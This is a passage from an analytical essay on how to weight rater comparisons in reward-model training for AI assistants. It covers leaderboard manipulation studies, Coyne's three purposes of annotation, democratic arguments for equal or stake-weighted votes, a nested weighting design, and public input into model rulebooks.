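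Someone who chooses prompts deliberately can prevent this cancelling out. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models to test how far a model could climb if people sent more prompts that suited it. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language. Some models rose as many as 15 places. Reka Core, for example, went from 33rd to 18th with extra Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 added votes could change a model's rank. Sorting prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of language produced gains of up to 14 places.

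This can work even when every vote reflects a real preference, because only the mix of votes is misleading. The size of the gains is less certain, because Fleisig and colleagues included languages with as few as 20 votes. In such a small sample, which language a model does best in depends partly on luck, and copying the votes hundreds of times repeats any chance results. New Hungarian prompts might therefore help Reka Core less than the copied votes did. The researchers also didn't try to manipulate the live site, whose main leaderboard has more than 5 million votes and would need proportionally more added prompts.

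As a defence, they suggest sorting prompts into groups and weighting the groups equally, so that adding many Hungarian prompts can't increase Hungarian's share. This would work against the attack they describe but could make dishonest voting easier. If 40 languages had equal weight, each vote in a language with 20 votes would count for 1/800 of the total, compared with 1/100,000 in a plain sum. A few dozen false votes in a rare language could then have a visible effect. Requiring a minimum number of votes before a group gets full weight, like the minimum for raters, would reduce this risk.

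Differences between languages also appear without manipulation. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to about 89,000 decisive LMArena votes on 52 models, grouped by language and by task. Rankings by language had much wider gaps between models than the overall ranking, while rankings by task alone were more like the overall one. Grok-4 was among the top five models overall but came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. The overall ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70 percent chance in only about one vote in ten, partly because the site tends to match models of similar strength.

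Small samples probably exaggerate these differences. Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had only about 50 votes, which a ranking of 52 models can fit closely by chance. Randomly formed groups had narrower gaps, which suggests that part of the language effect is real, provided those groups were equally small. Moondra and colleagues also report that five rankings together cover 96 percent of votes, compared with 21 percent for the overall ranking. But they count a vote as covered if any of the five predicts it well, so a ranking with wide gaps and its exact reverse would together also cover almost every vote.

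Their finding that tasks matter less than languages may depend on how broad the task categories are. They used ten overlapping categories, such as "creative writing" and "problem solving", whereas Chiang and colleagues found large differences between much narrower topics. PRISM's rankings also varied by topic.

The prompt mix doesn't affect every result. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive, in log-odds, as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted. The figure stayed at 1.37 when they removed duplicate prompts and when they reweighted the votes to match the mix of prompts in contests between unrelated models. Repeating an analysis with different prompt weights is an easy check, and a developer could do the same with a reward model.

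Even a well-chosen mix of prompts can't make one ranking suit everyone. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of users rank six models from a to f and 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so a user who tries only the top three models never sees f, the favourite of the 40 percent. If the two groups used AI for different tasks, giving the tasks equal weight would make all six models tie, which helps nobody choose. Haghtalab and colleagues instead design a single ranking in which any large group can find a model it likes near the top. Another solution is to rank models separately for different prompts. A reward model can already do something similar because its scores depend on the prompt. This helps when people disagree because they use the assistant for different things,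 but not when they want different answers to the same request.

### Frequency of use and stakes

Instead of weighting every prompt equally, a developer could weight each one by how often users send it, or by that frequency multiplied by the harm a bad answer would do.

Suppose 70 out of every 100 requests to an assistant are like the recipe in the earlier example, 25 are like the anatomy question and 5 are like the dosage question. Suppose also that a bad dosage answer does 50 times as much harm as a bad answer to either of the others. The table uses a single shared score gap and $\beta = 5$, as before.

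| Weighting | Recipe / anatomy / dosage | Direct's share | Chance of a direct response after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per prompt | 33% / 33% / 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Frequency of use | 70% / 25% / 5% | 70.5% | 99% |
| Frequency times stakes | 20% / 7% / 72% | 42% | 16% |

Weighting by frequency makes sense if the aim is to suit the average request. If a developer draws prompts at random from users' traffic, collects one comparison for each and keeps the duplicates, then giving every recorded prompt equal weight already weights requests by frequency, because common requests appear more often. Removing duplicates shifts weight towards rare requests, so this seemingly routine data cleaning can change what the reward model learns.

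The case against weighting prompts by frequency is that mistakes often matter least on common requests. A slightly dull recipe does little damage, but a user could act on a careless answer about a drug dose. Equal weight per prompt gives the dosage question more influence than frequency weighting does, but only because the question is rare, so a rare request about limericks would gain influence too.

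Weighting by stakes addresses this directly, but someone has to estimate the harm, because a comparison records which response a rater prefers and not how much depends on it. In this example, weighting by stakes favors caution if a bad dosage answer is more than 21.5 times as harmful as a bad recipe, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is. Heavy weights also reduce precision. With 100 comparisons on each prompt, the stakes weighting has an effective sample size of 175 out of 300.

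All three weightings force a choice between recipes and dosages only because the reward model in the table can't distinguish them. A model that can will learn to reward directness for recipes and caution for dosages under any of the three. A developer who worries about dosage questions would therefore do better to collect more comparisons on many different dosage questions than to multiply the weight of a few. New comparisons can help the model learn where caution about dosages should stop, whereas extra weight makes it follow the existing comparisons more closely.

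## What raters' judgments are for, and the weights each purpose supports

When a rater picks one of two answers about a drug dose, a developer could treat the choice as a guess at what the developer would have picked, as evidence of which answer is correct, or as a vote that the developer ought to respect. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these purposes extension, evidence and authority. Evidence can be about a fact, such as the right dose, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive.

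Coyne argues that the purpose should determine how a developer chooses raters, instructs them, checks their work and combines their answers, but gives no numerical weights. The formulas below go further by adding assumptions about raters' errors and, for authority, moral arguments from democratic theory.

### Extending the designers' judgment

Under extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge thousands of pairs themselves. If the designers think a rater got a judgment wrong, they have no reason to keep it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them.

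We can calculate the best weight for each rater's vote if we assume that rater $i$ agrees with the designers on a fraction $p_i$ of pairs, that raters err independently, and that the designers were equally likely beforehand to prefer either response. By Bayes' rule, a vote for a response then multiplies the odds that the designers would prefer it by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Multiplying these factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the best weight is $\ln\big(p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$. This is 2.20 for a rater who agrees 90 percent of the time and 0.41 for one who agrees 60 percent of the time, so one 90 percent rater outvotes five 60 percent raters. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero.

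Under extension, raters stand in for the designers. Equal weight per comparison is then right if all raters agree with the designers equally often, but only because their comparisons are equally informative. If one rater matched the designers perfectly, the designers could ignore everyone else. Coyne points out that complaints about unrepresentative raters are misplaced under extension, since we would expect the best stand-ins to resemble the designers. Coyne still thinks extension itself risks elitism because a few designers decide for everyone, though it also leaves the company clearly responsible for the result.

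### Evidence about a fact

Suppose a developer wants to know on what share of medical questions the direct answer is more accurate than the cautious one. Each rater judges a random sample of questions. Some raters have a lasting bias, such as a tendency to mistake confidence for accuracy. Rater $i$'s average over $N_i$ comparisons is then

$$x_i = \mu + b_i + e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the true share, $b_i$ is the rater's bias and $e_i$ is chance error. Write $\tau^2$ for the variance of the biases between raters and $\sigma^2$ for the noise in one comparison. More comparisons average out the noise but not the bias, so the variance of $x_i$ is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N_i$.

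If rater $i$ has total weight $W_i$ and the weights add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is $\sum_i W_i^2(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N_i)$. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one rater to another can't reduce this sum, which means that $W_i(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N_i)$ is the same for every rater. Therefore

$$W_i \propto \frac{1}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N_i}.$$

If $\tau^2 = 0$, a rater's weight is proportional to $N_i$, so every comparison has equal weight. If $\tau^2$ is much larger than $\sigma^2/N_i$, all raters have nearly the same weight. The mixed-effects model for medical trials uses the same weights, written in terms of the correlation within a cluster.

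For example, suppose the true share is about half and raters' biases have a standard deviation of 10 points, so $\tau^2 = 0.01$. A yes-or-no judgment has a total variance of 0.25, which leaves $\sigma^2 = 0.24$. A rater with 10 comparisons gets a weight of $1/0.034$, or 29, and a rater with 1,000 gets $1/0.01024$, or 98. The second rater made 100 times as many comparisons but gets only about 3.3 times the weight, and no number of comparisons would raise that above about 3.4 times.

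The table applies the formula to the simplified version of Anthropic's early data, in which 20 of the 115 raters made most of the comparisons but every rater made hundreds.

| Standard deviation of raters' biases | Best total weight for the 20 busiest raters |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% |
| 1 point | 55% |
| 3 points | 26% |
| 10 points | 18% |

Equal weight per rater would give the 20 busiest raters 17 percent of the total weight. When every rater has made hundreds of comparisons, even small lasting biases make equal weight per rater close to the most precise option.

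The formula also assumes that a rater's error is unrelated to how much that rater contributes. Medical statisticians call cluster size "informative" when outcomes or treatment effects depend on it (*Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*), and weights chosen for efficiency can then introduce bias (*Estimands in cluster trials*). Suppose half the raters make 1,000 comparisons each and overstate the direct answer's accuracy by 10 points, while the other half make 10 each and have no bias. The estimate is too high by 9.9 points with equal weight per comparison, 7.7 points with the formula and 5 points with equal weight per rater. For trials, Kahan and colleagues would allow the more efficient models only if there is a strong reason beforehand to believe that cluster size isn't informative. Developers rarely have such a reason, since careless raters may also work faster and so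 contribute more comparisons.

No weighting based only on counts would remove the error in this example. To find out which raters are biased, the developer needs some questions with known answers. Information about raters' backgrounds is unlikely to substitute for these questions, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistently people rated harm. Once the developer has measured each rater's accuracy, the log-odds weights from the previous section apply again, with the truth in place of the designers' preference.

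Coyne considers majority labels defensible for facts because of Condorcet's jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* lists the theorem's three assumptions: each voter is more likely than not to be right, votes sincerely and errs independently. If 10,000 such voters are each right 51 percent of the time, their majority is right about 97.7 percent of the time. (The encyclopedia gives 99.97 percent, which is too high.) The theorem also works in reverse, so collecting more judgments from raters who are usually wrong would make the label worse. If 101 raters are each right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because the wrong dose sounds more plausible, their majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

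Expertise helps with this, but the encyclopedia describes a "demographic objection" to rule by experts: any test of expertise tends to select people with similar backgrounds and therefore similar biases. Conitzer and colleagues expect diverse raters to give more accurate answers because they are less likely to miss something important. Similarly, Coyne argues that people outside a group often fail to anticipate harm to it. These arguments support including people from many groups, but not in proportion to population, because one person who notices a real danger can provide enough evidence of it.

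### Evidence about a community's views

When the target is what a community thinks, differences between raters are part of what the developer wants to measure. If group $g$ makes up a share $P_g$ of the community and its members' average view is $m_g$, the community's average view is

$$m = \sum_g P_g\, m_g.$$

We can estimate $m_g$ by averaging over each rater's $N_i$ comparisons, then over the group's $R_g$ raters. Each comparison then has weight $P_g/(R_g N_i)$, which is the post-stratification weight. Coyne recommends a representative pool for this purpose, and the formula adds a correction for a pool that isn't representative.

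A developer could use the variance formula within each group to gain precision, but only if busy raters have the same views as others in their group. Dividing by $N_i$ is safer because it doesn't need that assumption.

Coyne argues against majority labels when the goal is to estimate how a community's opinion is divided. Low agreement between raters is not a sign of bad data in that case, since raters from a divided community should disagree.

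The wording of the question can change the right weights. Suppose 30 percent of a community finds a word offensive. If a developer asks representative raters whether the word offends them, about 30 percent should say yes. If the developer asks whether it would offend most people, nearly all well-informed raters should say no. Answers to the second question are evidence about a fact, which is a reason to give more accurate raters more weight, and a sociologist could deserve more weight than ten random members of the public. A developer who mistook these answers for raters' own reactions would conclude that almost nobody is offended.

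### Authority and the case for equal votes

Raters have authority in Coyne's sense if a developer should act on their choices because of who they are, even if nobody can show that the choices are correct. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has this authority, but thinks a randomly chosen, representative group could act as a "mini-legislature" if the developer agreed to respect its decisions. Coyne mostly leaves open how to combine the group's votes, which depends on further moral argument.

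Philosophers have given several arguments for an equal say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Singer treats it as a fair compromise. When people disagree about how to run their shared lives, each in effect claims a right to decide for everyone, and each gives up the same amount by accepting one vote. Thomas Christiano notes that people are biased and often wrong about their own and others' interests, and that they have an interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals. Unequal votes would rest on somebody's disputed judgment of whose interests matter more, while everyone can check that votes are equal.

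Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, argue that the real requirement is that everyone has enough influence. But the value of one vote depends on how many votes other people have. If two people vote on how to divide a cake and one has more than half the voting power, it makes no difference whether the other has 49 percent or 1 percent. They also note that giving some people two votes and others one can suggest that those with one vote are lesser citizens.

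For an assistant, these arguments support equal weight per representative on each prompt, with no extra votes for people who work longer hours.

The best-known objection is that a persistent minority can have equal votes and still lose every time. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that real equality sometimes requires formally unequal procedures, such as federalism, because equal votes ignore the power that comes from numbers. One response is lottery voting, which Saunders (2010) describes in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. Everyone has an equal vote, but a randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, so a 40 percent minority gets its way 40 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can do much the same if the developer sets its strength so that the assistant reproduces the raters' split instead of magnifying the majority's lead. That may be fair for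 matters of taste, but few people would want a lottery to decide whether an assistant helps with something dangerous.

Another objection is that an assistant isn't a government, and dissatisfied users can leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that the freedom to leave can replace a say only when the group is large and anonymous and the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in a complex way. Users meet the first condition, but their interests in an assistant's behaviour are complex, and a cancelled subscription doesn't show which responses were at fault. People whose employer or school chose the assistant may not be able to leave.

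### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would replace equality with the principle that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. Under this principle, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself count as a stake.

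They give three arguments. Equal votes can be disrespectful when people who are barely affected overrule someone whose life depends on the outcome. People have more control over their own lives if they have more power over the decisions that affect them most. The third argument is a theorem about outcomes. Let $I_i(y)$ measure how well off person $i$ is under option $y$, and let $f$ be a function that can give extra importance to people who are worse off. In a vote between $y$ and $y'$, person $i$ has the weight

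$$\big|f(I_i(y)) - f(I_i(y'))\big|.$$

If everyone votes for their own interests, the supporters' total weight minus the opponents' total weight equals $\sum_i \big[f(I_i(y)) - f(I_i(y'))\big]$. So $y$ wins exactly when it does more good overall than $y'$, as measured by $f$. These majorities can't form a cycle, because the options are ranked by a single number.

In the college-admissions example, suppose 90 customers each lose one unit of benefit by reading about the Pell Grant, while 10 low-income students each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant loses 90 to 10 if everyone's vote counts equally, but wins 200 to 90 if votes are weighted by stakes. The developer still needs the votes, because a stake shows how much a decision affects someone but not which option serves them better.

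Ordinary comparisons don't show people's stakes, meaning how much they stand to gain or lose. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) studies "distortion", which measures how bad the winner of a vote can be for total welfare. Distortion has no limit without assumptions about voters' stakes, but reweighting voters by their stakes makes it possible to prove limits.

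Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair of options, because someone can have a large stake in one choice and almost none in the next. A developer who followed them would need a separate weight for each rater on each pair. Raters who choose between invented conversations usually have no personal stake in them, so the weights would have to reflect the stakes of the people the raters represent.

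Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also favour votes in proportion to how much a decision affects people, but object to basing stakes on a theory of justice. People disagree about justice, so a formula that assumes one theory settles a question they should vote on. This is a serious problem for a company, which would have to choose $f$ for millions of users. They also argue that someone who is badly off but barely affected could have a larger stake than someone whose life plans depend on the result. This objection seems weaker, because in the theorem a barely affected person normally has a small weight, unless $f$ gives extreme priority to the badly off.

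Goodin and Tanasoca's rival proposal would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. This resembles equal total weight per rater, except that people choose how to spread their weight. Someone with both diabetes and a recent bereavement would have to divide their influence between medical and emotional prompts, while someone with only one of these concerns could use all their influence on it. Angell and Huseby think each decision should be weighted separately, so that a second need doesn't reduce a person's say over the first.

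The practical objections are harder to answer. Wealthy people can have large financial stakes in many decisions, though Angell and Huseby reply that losing money needn't make someone's life much worse. They also acknowledge that collecting data on stakes may invade privacy. Users who reported their own stakes would have a reason to exaggerate them. If the developer estimated the stakes instead, Christiano's worry about biased judgments would apply to the developer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey present their principle as a general direction, not a ready-made method. The principle is most convincing when the difference in stakes is large and obvious to people on both sides, as it is between a patient and a curious bystander.

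### A drug dose, a joke and a grieving user

Suppose two answers give different maximum doses of a painkiller. Coyne classifies the accuracy of a dose as evidence about a fact, so neither popularity nor representation matters. If a pharmacist is right 95 percent of the time, the log-odds formula gives that pharmacist more weight than seven lay raters combined who are each right 60 percent of the time. Brighouse and Fleurbaey generally reject extra votes for competence, because experts have no special right to represent other people's interests. They accept them when voters share interests and differ only in what they know. Patients have the largest stake, but that doesn't make them better judges of the dose. If a reliable reference lists the maximum, the developer should use it instead of holding a vote.

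Under Coyne's scheme, judging a joke about a religion requires evidence about community standards, and the result depends on which community is used. Suppose followers of the religion are 5 percent of the public, and 80 percent of them find the joke offensive, as do 10 percent of everyone else. Then most followers find the joke offensive, but only 13.5 percent of the public does.

| Weighting | Share who find the joke offensive |
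|---|---|
| General public, equal per person | 13.5% |
| Followers and others, equal per group | 45% |
| Followers count 30 times as much as others | 53% |
| Followers only | 80% |

The first and last rows both accurately describe a community. The third row treats the question as a vote weighted by stakes, and followers need more than 25 times the weight of other people to win it. People would dispute whether followers have that large a stake.

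None of these figures is enough to decide whether the assistant should tell the joke. Coyne distinguishes asking whether something is offensive from asking whether it is offensive enough that the system shouldn't produce it. Raters who answer the first question give evidence, while those asked the second are invited to exercise authority. A developer could use population weights to estimate how many people the joke would offend, and then let equally weighted representatives decide how much offence is acceptable.

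The third prompt comes from a user whose father has just died, and the two replies differ only in tone. Coyne would generally leave style to the designers, because it has no correct answer and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. The weights would then depend on how well raters' judgments agree with the company's style guide. Coyne also allows designers to consult evidence about what customers like. If they do, the relevant population is the people who send such messages, not all users.

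The best tone to take with grieving people is partly a factual question, because one tone may help them cope better than another, and immediate preferences may not answer it. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients rate as comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Studies of bereaved people, or the judgment of experienced counsellors, would be better evidence than a quick comparison by someone imagining a loss.

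The user also has by far the largest stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should decide for themselves when only they have a stake, and this case comes close. If the user asks for plain information about funeral arrangements, that request should outweigh any average of raters' preferences for warmth. The weights then matter mainly for the default tone, when the user hasn't said what they want.

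### Mixed purposes

Many judgments serve more than one purpose, and Coyne thinks some combinations are incoherent, such as treating raters as independent representatives while removing them for disagreeing with the designers. Suppose 30 members of a representative panel of 100 belong to a minority. They each agree with the designers 60 percent of the time, while the other 70 panellists each agree 80 percent of the time. If the developer weights everyone by the log-odds of agreement, the minority's share of the weight falls from 30 to 11 percent. If the developer instead excludes anyone who agrees less than 75 percent of the time, the minority's share falls to zero.

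Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because the designers' opinion and the truth are different targets. They don't conflict when the designers only want the assistant to be accurate or to follow community standards. Raters should then aim for that target directly, and the weights for evidence apply. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne cites David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts deserve respect both because they tend to be right and because the jurors are chosen at random. The two purposes can still support different weights, since accuracy justifies unequal votes that a representative body might have to reject.

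Vague instructions can unintentionally mix purposes. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have answered according to company policy, their own opinion or community standards. No weighting can correct for this afterwards if the data don't show which question each rater answered. Coyne is most concerned about companies that describe their raters as independent experts or public representatives while keeping control of the results. Responsibility for harm may then appear to shift to raters who had little power to prevent it.

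### Separate judgments for separate dimensions

Coyne's main proposal is to split judgments into separate dimensions and give each its own raters, instructions and method of combining answers. For the reply about a painkiller, pharmacists could judge the dose while the company's style team judges the tone. If $r_d$ is the reward model for dimension $d$, a simple way to combine them is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_d a_d(x)\, r_d(x,y).$$

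The formula isn't Coyne's, but it illustrates the proposal. Raters can have different weights in each $r_d$, so a pharmacist can count for more on doses without counting for more on jokes. The developer still has to choose $a_d(x)$, the importance of each dimension on each prompt. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that training on overall judgments also sets these weights, only implicitly. Designers or representatives could choose $a_d(x)$, or it could be based on evidence, so the three purposes apply to this choice too.

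Setting every $a_d$ to 1 isn't neutral, because it gives more influence to dimensions on which raters agree more. If 95 percent of the weight on tone favours one reply, its lead on tone is $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.9 points. If 60 percent of the weight on accuracy favours the other reply, the other's lead on accuracy is 0.4 points. The reply with the popular tone would have the higher total, even if the other had the right dose. Agreement about tone doesn't make it more important than accuracy, so a developer might first reject answers with dangerous errors and then compare the tone of the rest.

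Coyne considers whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne assigns this question to authority, even though the winner is a matter of fact, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Separate dimensions can be useful for such political questions because representatives could decide whether the assistant answers them without also deciding who won.

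Separate pipelines cost more because each needs enough qualified raters, and a fixed budget covers fewer comparisons per dimension as dimensions are added. Coyne cites earlier work in which judging aspects separately gave better results than judging responses overall, but accepts that at some point another pipeline costs more than it is worth. Splitting is most useful when the purposes call for very different weights, as they do for a dose and the tone of the assistant's explanation.

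## Which weights can be defended for an assistant used by the public

Even if pharmacists judge drug doses and a style team judges tone, people will still want different things from an assistant on many other questions. A public assistant needs a default for how bluntly to criticise a user's plan, for example, or whether to take a side on universal basic income.

Four tests can help a developer choose the weights behind a public assistant's defaults. People whose preferences are outweighed should be able to accept the reasons for the weights. The result shouldn't change when someone merely splits or relabels the data. The weights should be hard to manipulate, and the developer should be able to apply them to data it can realistically collect.

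### How the four units do on these tests

Every unit fails the second test when someone splits it. If all units of one kind have equal weight, splitting one in two doubles the weight of its contents relative to the rest. A developer can record a ranking of nine responses as 36 comparisons or as only the eight between adjacent responses. One rater can open two accounts, one ethnic group can be divided into three, and one request can be worded two ways and counted as two prompts.

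Splitting one person into two accounts creates a false record, which an identity check can expose. But there is no correct answer to how many ethnic groups there are, or to whether two wordings make one prompt or two. People are the hardest unit to redefine, which is a good reason to base the weights on them.

| Unit | Easiest way to gain weight | Records needed besides the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
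| Comparison | Make more comparisons | None |
| Rater | Open more accounts | Who made each comparison |
| Group | Redraw the groups, or claim to belong to a small one | Each rater's attributes |
| Prompt | Submit a request in many wordings | Which requests count as the same |

Equal weight per rater is also the easiest to explain to people whose preference loses, because the developer can tell them that more raters disagreed with them. With equal weight per comparison, they might have lost because raters on the other side had time to make more comparisons, and few people would accept that explanation. Equal weight per comparison is easiest to defend for a factual question on which all raters are equally accurate, because no one's preference loses and the developer gets the most precise answer without recording anyone's identity.

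Equal weight per group makes the most sense when the groups have agreed to decide jointly, as the language communities of a bilingual country might for a shared public-service assistant. Without such an agreement, members of a large group could object that their votes count for less just because there are many people like them.

The best argument for equal weight per prompt is that people with unusual requests deserve good answers too. Someone with a rare disease shouldn't get a worse answer because most users ask about recipes. This argument depends on the interests of the people who send the prompt or are affected by the answer, since a prompt has no interests of its own.

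Giving equal weight to any of the four units doesn't stop near-copies of a response from changing which response wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number of copies depends on sampling and filtering as well as on people's preferences. In the example of the panicking presenter, the short-but-kind response had a Borda score of 0.725 and the blunt one had 0.55. Suppose the candidates include nine nearly identical versions of the blunt response, and raters are indifferent between them. The short-but-kind response then scores 0.505 and the blunt one 0.51, so the blunt response wins. Because all raters judge all pairs equally often in this example, the result is the same whether comparisons, raters or prompts count equally. To prevent this, the developer has to merge the near-copies or reduce their weight.

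### A nested design

A developer could use different units for different parts of the problem. Within each prompt, people would count equally after the developer corrects the sample of raters to match a declared target population. Prompts would count in proportion to their use or stakes. Groups would get no votes of their own, but the developer would check whether the result seriously harms any of them.

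Let $v_x$ be the weight of prompt $x$ and $P_g$ the share of group $g$ in the target population. Of the raters who judged prompt $x$, $R_{g,x}$ belong to group $g$, and rater $i$ made $n_{ix}$ comparisons on it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nested}} = \sum_x v_x \sum_i \frac{P_{g(i)}}{R_{g(i),x}} \cdot \frac{1}{n_{ix}} \sum_{n \in (i,x)} \ell_n,$$

where $g(i)$ is rater $i$'s group and the last sum covers that rater's comparisons on the prompt. Dividing by $n_{ix}$ gives each rater one vote per prompt, and the factor before it makes the votes match the population. If a group has no raters on a prompt, the developer has to merge it with another group or rescale the remaining weights.

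In the ten-rater example, the 80 extra comparisons on prompt 11 count as four votes. On each of the first ten prompts, the direct response has 25 percent support in group 1 and 100 percent in group 2. On prompt 11, it has 100 percent support in both groups. The table shows the response's overall share of support for different populations and patterns of use.

| Group 2's share of the target population | Prompt 11 is 5% of use | Prompt 11 is 20% of use |
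|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 52% |
| 40% | 57% | 64% |

The cautious response wins only in the top left cell, so the design doesn't settle the dispute by itself. It does make the result depend on the population and the mix of requests, which a developer can declare and defend, rather than on who had time to make extra comparisons.

Weighting can't correct for who saw which prompt. The direct response has 100 percent support on prompt 11 because the six cautious raters never judged that prompt. If the developer had assigned prompts at random, some of them probably would have judged it. Random assignment also makes manipulation harder, because raters can't choose which prompts they vote on.

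To check for serious losses, a developer needs to know how strongly people object to a response as well as how many object. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset in which about 1,000 participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, with larger numbers in either direction showing that they cared more. Suppose 90 percent of people rate a kind of joke 1 and 10 percent rate it −9. The average is zero, which looks like indifference, even though a tenth of people strongly object. If most of them belong to one religion, a check by group would reveal the problem. Such ratings are only a rough guide, because some people use extreme numbers for everything.

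A bad result for one group could also be due to chance. If each check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a developer who checks 22 independent groups has about a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, so it makes sense to recruit more raters from the group before changing anything. If the loss is real, the developer could look for a third response that both sides accept, or ask a representative panel to decide. Either approach protects a small group where it has a lot to lose, without giving it extra votes on matters such as spreadsheet formatting.

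The design requires several value judgments. Someone has to choose the target population, decide when two prompts count as the same, and choose whether to weight prompts by how often people use them or by how much is at stake. Using averages instead of majority verdicts is also a value judgment. So are the choices of which groups to check and how large a loss counts as serious, which the developer should make in advance.

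Giving each person an equal vote is one option among several. People who think that those with more at stake should have more say would weight raters as well as prompts, and people who distrust quick judgments might prefer a citizens' panel with time to deliberate. If groups have agreed to decide jointly, an equal vote for each person would break that agreement.

### Objections to the nested design

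In most preference datasets, each prompt has only one rater, so there are no votes to balance within a prompt. Developers can recruit more raters per prompt. Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge each of more than 2,500 sets of responses in Community Alignment, and CoVal has an average of about 17 participants per prompt. But with ten raters, the estimated vote share on a closely divided prompt has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and distinguishing a 55–45 split from a tie takes about 400 raters.

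A developer could instead treat all dosage questions, for instance, as one prompt and balance the votes within that topic. The developer could also predict the missing votes. Freedman's method learns a few scoring functions from everyone's comparisons and describes each rater by a set of weights on those functions. According to earlier work that Freedman cites, as few as ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new rater's weights. The developer can then predict how every rater would vote on any prompt and count the votes openly. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, because near-copies of a response don't change its result. But the predictions are probably least accurate for people with unusual preferences, since the method learns the scoring functions from the whole pool.

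Heavy users might object that they have more at stake than someone who opens the assistant once a month. The nested design already partly accounts for this if prompts are weighted by use. Suppose a tenth of users send 60 percent of the requests, mostly about programming. Programming then gets a large share of the weight, though everyone counts equally on each programming prompt. Giving heavy users extra votes on those prompts would count their use twice. If occasional users shouldn't help decide how the assistant writes code, the developer could declare a narrower population for programming prompts and still count each person once. Use is also a poor measure of stakes, since someone who asks a single question about a suicidal friend has more at stake than someone who generates a hundred product descriptions.

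An assistant's answers also affect people who don't use it. In one CoVal prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Job applicants could be harmed most by the answer, and they will never see the conversation. Weighting raters to match the assistant's users would leave out any applicants who don't use it, so the target population for such prompts should be broader. Nobody can list everyone an answer might affect, but the general public approximates that group better than the assistant's users do. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people who can't all give feedback could elect representatives or delegate their say to others.

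If an assistant is used worldwide, its developer has to choose between giving equal weight to each person and giving equal weight to each country. Of the five countries in Community Alignment, India has about two-thirds of the combined population, while France and Italy have about 3 percent each. With equal weight per country, one person in Italy would count about 25 times as much as one person in India. A developer can avoid part of this choice by setting some defaults, such as how formal to be, separately for each country, but still has to make it for rules that apply everywhere. People also disagree within countries. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found wide differences in every country over whether they preferred responses with traditional or secular values.

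Matching a population also requires personal data. In some places it is dangerous for people to reveal their religion or ethnicity, and a rater with a rare combination of attributes is easy to identify. The developer could limit collection to a paid panel that agrees to supply this data, and use broad categories. A survey firm could also keep the data and give the developer only a weight for each rater, though a very high weight would still suggest that the rater belongs to an underrepresented group. The firm would then have to run the checks for serious losses, because the developer wouldn't know who belongs to which group.

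### Written rules and public input

Developers now set much of an assistant's behaviour with written rules. This leaves raters less to decide but raises the question of whose preferences shape the rules. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the same aggregation problem "one level up".

OpenAI calls its rulebook the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution that, according to the company's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), directly shapes their behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside Anthropic, along with several Claude models. Microsoft published its own rules in September 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for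 AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little independent guidance on writing such documents.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026 and asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance. An open invitation like this probably attracts people with strong views and spare time, as voluntary clicks do.

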